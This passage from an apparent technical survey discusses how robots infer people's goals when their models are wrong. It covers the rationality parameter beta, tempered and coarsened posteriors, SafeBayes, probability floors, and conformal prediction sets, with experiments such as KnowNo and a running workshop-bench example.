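In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran the joint inference of goal and $\beta$ on a graphics processor, which let them update the predictions for one person about 125 times a second. They then sent a wheeled robot through a room with up to five people. With several people present, they met the opposite problem, because the predictions filled most of the free space and the robot became too cautious to move efficiently.

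Their remedy was to treat anyone standing still as almost certain not to set off at speed. The probability of a sudden start is then close to the zero that Cromwell's rule warns against, though only until the camera sees the person move. Lu and colleagues also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and people not behaving as the model predicted. They report no comparison with a fixed $\beta$, so the experiment shows that the method can run in a crowded room, but not how much safety it adds.

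### How long it takes to notice

A robot with a wrong model of a person is in most danger before it notices the error. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated the shortest time in which a robot can notice. They treat the robot's belief as a physical system that the person's movements steer, and search for the movements that would lead it to the right conclusion soonest.

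In one example, a robot in a bookshop expects a customer to walk to the door. It considers only two values of $\beta$, one and zero, and counts as having noticed its mistake when it gives zero a probability of 90%. Starting from even odds, the minimum time this takes ranges from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the customer starts. The robot makes an observation every 0.45 seconds, so this is two to six observations.

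The difference comes from the customer's surroundings. Someone in the open space near the door can walk directly away from it, a move that fits the model poorly. Someone in a cramped corner can only go left or up, and either move could begin a route to the door. Bajcsy and colleagues conclude that a robot should be more careful around people in confined spaces, where it will be slower to notice that it has misjudged them.

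They also found that detection takes longer when the robot starts with more trust in its model. The reason is visible in the arithmetic of odds. To reach 90% doubt, the odds in favour of doubt have to reach 9 to 1. Suppose that each observation multiplies them by 3, and that the customer walks at 0.6 metres per second, as in the bookshop:

| Initial trust in the model | Factor the evidence must supply | Observations | Time | Distance walked |
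|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 2 | 0.9 s | 0.5 m |
| 90% | 81 | 4 | 1.8 s | 1.1 m |
| 99% | 891 | 7 | 3.2 s | 1.9 m |

A robot can also develop an optimistic prior on its own, after watching somebody behave predictably for a long time. It is then as slow to react as the workshop robot was when its colleague changed her mind. Fisac and colleagues' drone limits this delay by gradually giving less weight to old evidence.

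All these times are best cases, in which the person happens to move as informatively as possible. The colleague walking round the crate wasn't trying to inform the robot, and a real customer might take much longer to give it a clear signal. The best case is still useful as a lower limit. If a robot needs at least two seconds to notice its mistake, it shouldn't rely on a plan that becomes dangerous after one second.

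Bajcsy and colleagues used the same tool to study when a self-driving car should commit. The car is turning left at a junction, and an oncoming driver may go straight or turn. The car can guard against both possibilities throughout, or do so for a while and then plan for only one. In the table, a negative gap means a collision.

| Car's plan | Prior | Average smallest gap between cars | Average distance left to its goal |
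|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against both throughout | none needed | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| Commits after about 0.33 s | correct | 0.19 m | 5.13 m |
| | uniform | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| | incorrect | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| Commits after the calculated worst-case time | correct | 0.58 m | 2.33 m |
| | uniform | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |
| | incorrect | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

Waiting for the worst-case time left a slightly smaller gap than guarding against both manoeuvres throughout, but got the car much closer to its goal. The prior also had almost no effect on safety, because by then the car had enough observations to overcome a bad one. But "worst case" here covers only drivers who want one of the two listed manoeuvres and whose actions are reasonably probable for that manoeuvre under the model, so it excludes, for example, a driver who pulls over to check a map.

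### A push with no known reason

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea from a pedestrian going about her own business to a user who physically moves the robot. A jointed arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The user can guide the arm through the whole movement as a demonstration, or push it while it moves to correct it.

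Here the robot infers an *objective*, a set of weights $\theta$ on features of the movement, such as how near the cup stays to the table and how far it keeps from a laptop. If a user cares about something the robot has no feature for, such as keeping the cup upright or the arm away from her body, no setting of the weights can represent it.

For demonstrations, the robot keeps a joint belief over 19 combinations of weights and nine values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100. All the weight combinations have the same overall size, because otherwise doubling the weights and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions, and $\beta$ would mean nothing by itself. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm with a particular aim in mind, and then examined what the robot would have inferred.

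| What people tried to show | Did the robot have the feature? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with high $\beta$, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from the user's body | No | No clear favourite, and low $\beta$ |
| The same, from another starting position | No | "Keep away from the laptop" with high $\beta$, from some demonstrations |
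| Keep close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a single demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The first two rows show the results the method should produce. In the second, the joint belief was concentrated on low values of $\beta$, where every objective predicts much the same behaviour, so the robot had no grounds for choosing one.

### Judging a push by its wasted effort

The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to respond while somebody is pushing it. Bobu and colleagues therefore devised a shortcut that estimates $\beta$ without first working out the objective. They assume that the user decides how the features should change and then tries to achieve this with as little effort as possible. The robot looks at how a push changed the features it knows about, and calculates the gentlest push that would have changed them in the same way. The estimate is

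$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

where $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ is the gentlest equivalent, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the user can push, and $\lambda$ sets how much effort matters. The less effort the user wasted, the higher the estimate.

Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table. A user who wants the cup lower pushes straight down and wastes almost no effort, so $\hat\beta$ is high. Another user twists the gripper to bring the cup upright, which happens to lower it by a centimetre. A light downward push would have lowered it just as far, so the robot counts most of the effort in the twist as wasted, and $\hat\beta$ is low.

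To find out how low is suspicious, Bobu and colleagues recorded single pushes from 12 more people, whom they had told what to correct. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature ($p = 0.0017$). They used these recordings to convert each new estimate into a probability that the robot can explain the push. This probability then scales what the robot learns:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\, w\,\big(\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)\big)$$

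Here $\Phi(x_R)$ gives the features of the planned path, $\Phi(x_D)$ those of the path as the push has bent it, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The factor $w$ is the probability that the push was explainable, given its efficiency and the features it changed. At $w = 1$ the robot learns from the push in the ordinary way, and at $w = 0$ it learns nothing. (This resembles tempering, except that each push sets its own discount.)

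Scaling slows mistaken learning but doesn't prevent it. If $w$ is 0.1 for each of ten similar twists, together they change the weight on height about as much as one fully trusted push ($w = 1$).

A separate study tested the method on 12 people who had never used the robot. Each corrected the arm in four tasks, twice with a robot that learned fully from every push and twice with one that estimated $\beta$. In two of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that the person was trying to correct. Estimating $\beta$ in those tasks brought the arm's movement significantly closer to the one the person wanted ($p = 0.001$), and the weights changed less. In the other two tasks it made no significant difference ($p = 0.9991$), so estimating $\beta$ did no detectable harm when the robot's model was adequate.

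Participants also reported less unwanted learning with the new method ($p = 0.0046$), such as having to undo the effects of their own corrections. But their answers showed no significant difference in whether the robot had done the task as they wanted ($p = 0.348$) or had understood what they wanted ($p = 0.46$). Those answers cover all four tasks, including the two in which both robots should have done well. Still, they fit what the method does, because when somebody tries to straighten a tilted cup, the robot avoids drawing a false conclusion about the table but doesn't learn to straighten the cup.

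### When a bad fit passes for noise

In the third row of the demonstration table, the robot became confident of the wrong objective. People were steering the cup away from their bodies, but from the new starting position, some of their routes also kept it well clear of the laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop and none for bodies, so it was confident that people were avoiding the laptop, which fit those routes well. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, those that didn't avoid the laptop lowered the robot's confidence, although it still rated avoiding the laptop as slightly more likely than the alternatives.

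A richer set of hypotheses makes such accidents more common, because it is more likely to contain one that fits. In the workshop example, this can undo the benefit of inferring $\beta$. The robot's odds stayed near even when it had two values of $\beta$ to choose from. If it also has a third value between them, at which 60% of steps go towards the goal, then "She wants A and is rather careless about it" fits the walk round the crate perfectly.

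At the expected counts, and with equal priors on all six combinations, the odds for A are 2.3 to 1 after 25 steps and 8.5 to 1 after 100. They pass 1,000 to 1 at about 345 steps, and the robot takes the bench apart. The extra value of $\beta$ made the robot's model of her steps more accurate but its conclusion about her goal worse. This robot is still better than the original, which needed only 25 steps, because a short walk would end before it did any damage.

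Bobu and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their method. A robot with many hypotheses can mistake the absence of the right one for slight noise, and a single demonstration won't expose the error. They propose collecting more data in more varied circumstances, since one wrong hypothesis is unlikely to explain everything a person does across them. The variety is essential because hundreds of steps around the same crate only repeat the same misleading evidence, whereas a single walk from the other side of the workshop could show whether a hypothesis is missing.

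Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose a way to create that variety deliberately. When someone drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also change the arm's posture, its path and its distance from everything else on the table. In the proposed method, the person moves the objects instead, and the robot repeats the same motion. If the motion becomes acceptable once the laptop has moved, the laptop's position must have been the problem.

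They tested this with a cup standing next to the laptop, where only the laptop needed avoiding. None of the learning methods they tried could distinguish the two objects using corrections to the arm. When the laptop moved and the arm's path stayed the same, one method learned roughly the right rule, while the others marked out too wide an area or failed to link the problem to the laptop. The researchers generated the corrections themselves, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop, or want to.

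A low $\beta$ can also mean either that a feature is missing or that the model of how people behave is wrong, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two. In their fourth test, the robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance over the whole path, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup to table height at once and keep it there. People lowered the cup gradually because it had coffee in it, so single demonstrations looked like poor attempts to the robot.

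Clumsiness has the same effect. By the shortcut's logic, a user with a tremor or no experience with robots wastes more effort on each push. The robot would then be more likely to treat their corrections as unexplainable and learn less from them, even when it has the feature they care about.

### Stopping, falling back or ignoring

The two robots in these experiments respond very differently when they notice a bad fit. When the drone loses confidence in its model, it makes less certain predictions about the pedestrian and usually gives her more space. The arm instead learns less from the user and continues mostly as before.

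Bobu and colleagues suggest that the right response depends on the setting. When a person and a robot are working together, the robot can stop and ask for clarification whenever low values of $\beta$ dominate for every objective. When the robot is doing a task near a person who occasionally corrects it, they say it may be appropriate for the robot to ignore corrections it can't explain. A planner that averages over the whole belief needs no separate rule, because if $\beta$ is zero for every objective, its posterior equals its prior and it acts as though the person had done nothing.

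Falling back on the prior is only as safe as the prior itself. It protected bench B because the robot had started with even odds. If the designer had thought that hardly anyone used bench B and given it a prior of 1 in 2,000, the robot would have fallen back to odds of 1,999 to 1 for A and taken bench B apart. For the arm, the prior is worse than uninformative because it is the plan that the user is pushing against.

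Ignoring the push is a poor response because it discards good evidence that the user objects to something the robot is doing now, even though the robot may not know what. An arm moving a hot drink towards her chest can slow down when she shoves it away, even if it has no feature for chests. Ignoring a push makes more sense when it is an accidental bump, but a push that looks inefficient could be a bump or an objection, and stopping for a bump usually delays the robot by only a few seconds.

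A robot makes better use of an objection if it asks about it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot arm asks the user for help when its estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold. The user teaches it the missing feature by moving the arm from places where the problem is severe to places where it is absent, for example from directly above the laptop outwards in several directions. The robot learns the new feature from these movements and adds it to its list with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain and uses it as the first evidence about the feature's weight. In the experiments, objectives learned this way carried over better to new situations than those learned from full demonstrations, and required less human input.

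Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, make the question more specific by giving each feature its own $\beta$ and looking at how much the feature varies between demonstrations. People paying attention to the distance from the laptop keep it fairly constant. If it varies widely, either they didn't care about the laptop or they were busy keeping the cup upright, and the demonstrations alone can't show which. So the robot says it is uncertain how to handle that distance and asks for more demonstrations given with the distance in mind.

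They tested the question with 12 people and a real robot arm. When the robot asked about a specific feature, the demonstrations that followed improved the learned objective by 0.021 on a normalised scale. The objective got worse by 0.018 when the robot asked for more demonstrations without saying why, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. Even after the specific question, the objective got worse unless the robot gave extra weight to the feature it had asked about. So much of the benefit of asking seems to come from the robot being able to link the answer to a particular feature.

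The question didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it. Five liked it best, five preferred to see the robot's own attempt first, and two preferred no guidance. The robot always named the right feature in this study, so participants never had to deal with a mistaken question. The method can also only ask about features already on a list of candidates. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses the features that demonstrations left unclear to choose which preferences to ask people about.

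A robot that asked about every odd movement would interrupt people too often. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes inference without a fixed list of goals, in which a robot asks only when it expects the answer to be worth the interruption. The robot bases that judgement on its beliefs about the person's goal, which may be wrong. If it is falsely certain of a goal, it will expect to learn nothing by asking, so it has to check whether any known goal fits before it decides whether to ask.

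All of this assumes the robot has someone to ask. The arm's user has a hand on it and wants it to understand. But the pedestrian may never look up from her phone, and the colleague in the workshop doesn't know the robot is planning to take the bench apart. With bystanders, the robot often has to choose its default without help. If it leaves the bench alone and the colleague really wanted A, it loses 1 but can still take the bench apart tomorrow.

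## Tempered posteriors and calibrated sets of goals

A robot that infers $\beta$ starts to discount a person's behaviour once no listed goal explains it. A blunter safeguard is to discount all the evidence from the start, on the assumption that the model is probably wrong somewhere. A *tempered posterior* does this by raising the likelihood to a power $\eta$ between zero and one:

$$P_\eta(g \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{P(g)\,\prod_i P(x_i \mid g)^{\eta}}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\,\prod_i P(x_i \mid g')^{\eta}}$$

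This is Bayes' rule when $\eta$ is one, and the posterior stays at the prior when $\eta$ is zero. In between, $n$ observations count for about as much as $\eta n$ observations normally would. In the workshop, $\eta = 1/2$ turns the 4-to-1 evidence from a single step into 2-to-1 evidence.

### A regression with too many easy points

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) deliberately produces a failure that led to much of the interest in tempering. In the simplest version, the task is to fit a curve to points whose true relationship is a flat line, $y = 0$. Each point has a 50% chance of lying exactly at (0, 0). Otherwise, $x$ is drawn at random between −1 and 1, and $y$ is zero plus noise. The model wrongly assumes that the noise is equally large for every point, when about half the points have none. The candidate curves are polynomials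 of degree 0 to 50, so the flat line is among them.

After 100 points, the average curve under the ordinary posterior bends well away from the right line, even though the exact points lie on that line and should help. The posterior blends many complicated curves. This blend predicts very precisely at $x = 0$, where half the data are, and that gain outweighs its errors everywhere else.

In their main experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen replaced the polynomials with 50 or 100 possible explanatory variables, of which only four mattered. Ordinary Bayesian inference favoured models with far too many variables. For roughly the first 100 observations, its average squared error was about three times that of the best model and larger than it predicted. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 variables than with 50. When the noise really was equal everywhere, it did very well.

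Their remedy, *SafeBayes*, chooses the power from the data. It tries a list of powers from 1 down to 1/256. For each one, it goes through the observations in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and scores how well that posterior predicts the next. It then picks the power with the lowest total loss:

$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_\eta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim P_\eta(\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\big[-\ln P(x_i \mid \theta)\big]$$

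The usual Bayesian score averages the predictions of all the hypotheses $\theta$ before taking the logarithm, so a mixture can score well for predictions that none of its members would make. SafeBayes takes the logarithm for each hypothesis first and then averages the losses. When Grünwald and van Ommen used the usual score to choose the power, they got a value close to one, which did not help.

In the polynomial example, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many observations as it did with a correct model to reach the same accuracy, which is reasonable when half the points carry little information. With a correct model, it performed slightly worse than ordinary inference. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open whether real data cause the same problem.

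### Why SafeBayes would not save the bench

Unlike the regression posterior, which failed by staying spread over many hypotheses, the workshop robot's posterior fails by settling quickly on one wrong goal. Grünwald and van Ommen discuss this case too, in a small example that happens to use the workshop's numbers, with hypotheses of 20% and 80% and a true rate of 60%. The posterior settles on 80% exponentially fast, which is a success by their standard because 80% is closer to the true rate.

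SafeBayes would therefore choose a power of one for the workshop robot, which means no tempering. It picks the power whose posterior best predicts her steps, and "she wants A" predicts them better than "she wants B". Averaged over possible walks, the loss at each step is 0.778 plus 0.277 times the probability the robot gives to bench B. Lowering the power leaves more probability on B, on average, and so increases the loss.

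It is more useful when her steps split evenly. The odds then keep swinging between the benches, and each time they pass through even, the two hypotheses have equal weight but predict different next steps. Grünwald and van Ommen argue that these differences add up to far more than a Bayesian who trusted the model would expect, so a running total of them would reveal that the model is wrong. A robot with a spanner may act before the total is large enough to show this.

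A simpler check would work better for the walk round the crate. If she wanted A and the model were right, only 1.7% of 25-step walks would have 15 or fewer steps towards A. If she wanted B, 15 or more would be even rarer. Both hypotheses therefore look doubtful, even though the odds favour A over B by 1,024 to 1.

### What statisticians tune the power to achieve

*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews ways of choosing the power. When the model is wrong, the spread of the posterior generally doesn't match how much the best-fitting estimate would vary between datasets. Most methods choose the power to reduce that mismatch. Some aim directly at *coverage*, meaning that a 95% interval should contain its target in 95% of repeated studies.

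A single power can widen or narrow a posterior but can't change its shape. It therefore corrects the uncertainty about every parameter only if that uncertainty is off by the same factor for all of them. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) states this condition precisely. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) reports a test in which doubling or quadrupling a calibrated power made intervals miss their target much too often, while reducing it made them needlessly wide. The same paper notes that a leading rule for setting the power by resampling the data can fail.

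A designer also can't simply pick the power that predicts best. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) points out that with enough data, predictions hardly depend on the power.

These methods have a more basic problem when used to infer goals. They calibrate the uncertainty around the best-fitting hypothesis, which in the workshop is bench A, so a robot with perfect coverage in this sense would be certain of A. Choosing a power that makes the robot's beliefs about benches reliable would again require an outside record of what people wanted.

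### Discounting her steps

With a fixed power of 0.25, the odds for A after $a$ steps towards A and $b$ towards B are $4^{(a-b)/4}$. The robot now needs a surplus of 20 steps instead of five, so at the expected counts it starts dismantling the bench after 100 steps instead of 25. This delay helps if walks are short, since the chance that the robot dismantles the bench within 40 steps falls from 83% to 4%, but on a long enough walk it still dismantles the bench every time.

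With equal priors, no positive power can change which bench the robot favours. Knowing about the crate would have changed the likelihood ratio for a step towards A from 4 to 4/3, and for a step towards B from 1/4 to 1/2. No single power makes both changes, because the crate changed the direction of the evidence as well as its strength. In this example, a power of 0.25 has the same effect as assuming that people take 59% of their steps towards their goal. Under that assumption, "She wants A" fits the walk round the crate almost perfectly.

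A power of 1/10 still corrects exactly for the camera that takes ten frames of each step, but only if the power matches the number of copies. If a quicker step appears in only five frames, it counts as half a step.

Miller and Dunson (2019), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, let the power shrink as data accumulate. They suppose that the observations are a slightly distorted version of data that the model does describe. So they ask how probable it is that the model would produce data *close* to the observations, with closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The size of the distortion is unknown, and they give it an exponential distribution with mean $1/\alpha$. The result is approximately a tempered posterior with power

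$$\eta_n = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}$$

The effective number of observations, $n\eta_n$, can never exceed $\alpha$, however long the robot watches.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. They set $\alpha$ to 1,250 to tolerate a distortion of about two percentage points. If the coin then lands heads 51% of the time, the ordinary posterior eventually rejects fairness, while the coarsened one still favours it. The coarsened posterior also rejects fairness at 56%, which is well outside the tolerance.

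Suppose the workshop robot uses $\alpha = 10$. Her expected surplus towards A is $0.2n$, so the exponent of 4 is

$$0.2n \times \frac{10}{10+n}$$

which approaches 2 as the walk gets longer. The expected odds therefore never exceed $4^2$, or 16 to 1.

This limit can be read as a ratio of two probabilities. The divergence of each hypothesis is the size of the smallest distortion that would explain her steps under that hypothesis, 0.105 for A and 0.382 for B. With $\alpha = 10$, the robot gives a 35% probability to a distortion of at least 0.105 and a 2.2% probability to one of at least 0.382, a ratio of 16. The robot can therefore allow for something like the crate without knowing what it is.

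The table compares these discounts with a floor on each goal's probability, described below. The last column assumes that she wants A and walks as the robot's model predicts.

| Method | Expected odds for A after 25 steps | After 100 steps | Chance of ever dismantling B in error (crate) | Average steps before rightly dismantling B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 1,024 | about a trillion | 100% | 8 |
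| Power of 0.25 | 5.7 | 1,024 | 100% | 33 |
| Power of 10/(10+n) | 7.2 | 12 | 2.5% | 50 |
| 1% of an equal prior mixed in | 167 | 199 | 0% | never |

Coarsening does best here because it distinguishes a mild lean from a strong one. A share of 60% never takes the expected odds past the threshold, but a share of 80% does. The remaining 2.5% risk comes mostly from walks that happen to start with a long run of steps towards A.

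The result depends on choosing $\alpha$ well. With $\alpha$ below about 8, the robot would hardly ever dismantle the bench, even when it should. With $\alpha$ above about 25, the crate would again be enough to make the robot dismantle it. With $\alpha = 10$, the robot would also fail if the obstacle sent her towards A in more than about 75% of her steps. So the designer has to know roughly how misleading the floor can be.

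Miller and Dunson offer a graphical method for choosing $\alpha$ when no such knowledge is available. The user looks for the point beyond which a more complicated model barely fits better. The method suits a choice between simple and complicated models, but the two benches are equally complicated.

Another of their experiments is closer to what a robot would need. They sorted blood cells into types, using datasets that an expert had already sorted by hand. On one dataset, the expert found three types, but the ordinary posterior typically had 13 sizeable clusters. Miller and Dunson chose $\alpha = 200$ because it gave the best agreement with the expert on six datasets, and then tested it on six others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the ordinary posterior scored between 0.45 and 0.62, and the coarsened one between 0.67 and 0.998.

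The lowest of the coarsened scores, 0.67, would have been 0.94 with $\alpha = 500$. So even with an expert's labels, the best amount of discounting varied between datasets of the same kind. Too much coarsening also leaves the posterior vague when the data are good enough to support a definite conclusion.

### A floor under every goal

A designer can also stop any listed goal from becoming too improbable. After computing the posterior, the robot mixes in a small share $\varepsilon$ of an equal distribution over all $K$ listed goals:

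$$P'(g) = (1-\varepsilon)\,P(g \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With two benches and a share of 1%, the probability of B never falls below 0.5%, so the odds for A never exceed 199 to 1. The robot's threshold is higher than that, so it never dismantles B, even if she has walked straight to A, sat down and started work.

The floor stops the robot from taking any action whose possible loss is more than 199 times its gain, whatever the evidence, but it offers little protection below that ratio. If the bench were worth 100 instead of 1,000, the robot would still take it apart after a short misleading walk. The ban is worth having if the robot would otherwise be wrong often enough, which for the bench means in more than about one dismantling in a thousand.

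The protection weakens as the list of goals grows. With 11 goals, a 1% share gives each goal only 0.09%, which is no longer enough to protect the bench. A designer who adds goals to make the list more complete must also increase the share.

If the robot carries the floored probabilities into its next update, the floor also helps it recover faster when the person changes their mind, much as allowing a 1% chance of switching goals does.

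None of these methods helps with a goal that nobody listed. Tempering and coarsening leave its probability at zero, and the floor divides its 1% among the goals on the list.

### How often confident guesses are wrong

To set a power or a floor sensibly, a designer has to know how overconfident goal inference is in practice. *WoRD* provides one of the more direct measurements, testing several methods on recordings of cars at German roundabouts and pedestrians at intersections, where the road user's eventual exit is known. Cars heading for different exits follow the same arc for most of the way, so a calibrated observer should stay undecided until late.

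The measure is how often a method gives the wrong exit a probability of at least 92%. Each test used a location absent from the training data.

| Method | Cars: true exit ranked first | Cars: confident and wrong | Pedestrians: true exit ranked first | Pedestrians: confident and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WoRD* | 71% | 14% | 66% | 17% |
| Particle filter | 63% | 25% | 54% | 29% |
| OWR | 53% | 30% | 31% | 48% |
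| Neural classifier | 63% | 48% | 57% | 51% |

OWR and the particle filter rely on hand-written models of how things move. The classifier learns to predict the exit directly, and its training rewards it for putting all the probability on one answer. *WoRD* learns from recorded paths how people travel to each goal and then applies Bayes' rule.

The paper defines the confident-and-wrong rate as a share of all moments, but the figures can't all fit that definition. The classifier ranked the true exit first 63% of the time with cars, so it can't have been confidently wrong more than 37% of the time. The rates would make sense as shares of the confident guesses only. On either reading, a calibrated method would score at most 8%, because guesses made with at least 92% confidence should be wrong no more than 8% of the time. By that standard, even *WoRD*, which describes its posterior as calibrated,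 is overconfident on real traffic, although much less so than the other methods.

Measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In the simplest simulated world, the classifier ranked the true goal first more often than *WoRD* did (88% against 85%), but its confident-and-wrong rate was five times as high.

### From probabilities to a set of options

If a system's probabilities are unreliable, a designer can use *conformal prediction*, which returns a set of answers instead of a probability. The method uses a record of past cases to make the set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate.

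*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a household planner built on this principle. In one example, a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five letters, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.

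The scores may be badly calibrated, so the researchers compare them with experience. They collect 400 scenarios and label the right answer in each. For every scenario, they record one minus the score of the right answer, which is large when the model rated that answer poorly. They then sort these values from smallest to largest. For a failure rate $\epsilon$ and $N$ scenarios, the threshold $\hat q$ is the value at position

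$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

With $N = 400$ and a failure rate of 15%, that is position 341. In a new scenario, the set contains every option with a score of at least $1-\hat q$, so a $\hat q$ of 0.9 would include every option with a score of 0.1 or more. If only one option qualifies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it shows the person the set and asks them to choose.

If the new scenario comes from the same source as the other 400, its right answer is equally likely to occupy any position in the combined ranking of 401, so the chance that the set contains it is at least 341/401, or 85%. This guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. An overconfident model gives low scores to some right answers, which lowers the threshold for entering the set, so the sets grow and the robot asks more often.

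(The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn. To be 99% sure that it holds for the one they did draw, Ren and colleagues tighten the target, in this case to a failure rate of roughly 11%.)

The researchers tested the planner on two real robots. One sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, over several steps, with a target of 75%. The other worked in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. The rival method also formed sets, but it used the model's probabilities without correcting them, adding options from the most probable down until their total probability passed a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often.

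| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Rival | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Rival | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The planner met its targets for choosing the right plan. Its task completion rate in the kitchen was lower, because the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in carrying out the plan, such as dropping the bowl. It also asked for help often, in two-thirds of the kitchen scenarios and at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favor the options labelled D and E, the planner still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios.

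Tempering has no equivalent of the fifth option, "an option not listed here", which allows for goals that nobody listed. This option can be the right answer in some of the calibration scenarios, so the guarantee covers those cases too. If it is right and the set contains it, the person tells the robot what to do instead.

### What the percentage leaves out

An 85% guarantee allows failures in 15% of scenarios, and it doesn't limit which ones. Suppose the workshop robot calibrated its sets on 400 past walks, and a crate had misled it in 20 of them. At a failure rate of 15%, up to 59 of the sets can leave out the right answer, including the sets for all 20 of these walks. Bench B would then be missing from the set whenever a crate was in the way. At a rate of 2%, at most seven sets can leave out the right answer, so B would stay in the set on at least 13 of the 20 walks.

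The errors can also all fall on one person. If a household's cook gives 90% of the instructions and a guest gives the other 10%, a robot guaranteed to misunderstand no more than 10% of instructions could misunderstand every one of the guest's and still meet that guarantee.

The failure rate also ignores how bad a failure is. Dismantling the bench makes sense only if the robot is wrong less than about once in a thousand times. To guarantee a failure rate of 0.1% without simply putting every option in every set, the method needs at least 999 labelled walks. Being 99% sure of the guarantee, as Ren and colleagues want to be, takes 4,603. Even then, the rate applies to all walks, and the robot acts only on those where the set has one member. If that happens in a tenth of walks, and all the failures fall among them, the robot is wrong in 1% of the cases where it reaches for the spanner. (As Ivanova,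 Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, mention, Lidard and colleagues proposed a version of the planner in 2024 that takes the risk of a wrong action into account.)

Ren and colleagues list further conditions. The text given to the language model must describe the objects correctly, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer the robot's questions faithfully.

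### New people, new kitchens and new settings

The condition most likely to fail is that new scenarios come from the same source as the calibration scenarios. If a robot learned its threshold in homes where "the bowl" nearly always meant the plastic one, the right answer usually scored high, so the threshold lets in few alternatives. In a home where somebody prefers ceramic, the right answer may score too low to enter the set. The set then contains a single option, which the robot carries out without asking. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting the examples from the robot's own user, which would help, but even the simpler of their 400-example sets took about an hour and a half to label.

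Ivanova and colleagues retested the planner and two other conformal methods on a harder collection of 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, each paired with a clear version. The original collection had 170 ambiguous instructions in simple scenes with three or four objects. The researchers also distinguished ambiguities that call for a question from those that common sense should usually resolve. For example, a robot should ask which mug the user wants, but not whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad.

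All the methods had difficulty with this collection. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the probabilities a language model gives to its possible next words are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models, all now old, so the result is little evidence of how often current models would fail. A poor measure of uncertainty doesn't contradict the guarantee, though, because a robot can reach 85% by asking about everything.

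The source can change even if the people and the kitchen stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) finds that, even on the same tasks, changing how a language model runs after calibration can alter its scores enough to undermine the guarantee. An engineer who adjusts the model's settings after installing the robot may therefore need a new threshold.

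*When Environments Shift* (2026) proposes a way to recalibrate without collecting new data each time. The method assumes that the change depends on something the robot can measure, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how other agents' movements vary with that quantity. The robot then measures the current density, generates artificial examples to match, and calibrates on those, with an extra margin in case they are inaccurate. In simulation, this kept the robot's plans safe under several kinds of change. The method would help in the workshop if someone had measured how cluttered the floor was.

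The robot doesn't need bystanders to answer its questions, because if both benches are in the set of possible goals, it can leave both alone. The bigger obstacle is that it has no record of what they wanted. In traffic, a camera eventually records which exit each driver took. But if the workshop robot dismantles bench B while a bystander is still walking, she can no longer go and work there, so the evidence of whether that was her goal is lost.

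## Language-model assistants that settle on one reading too early

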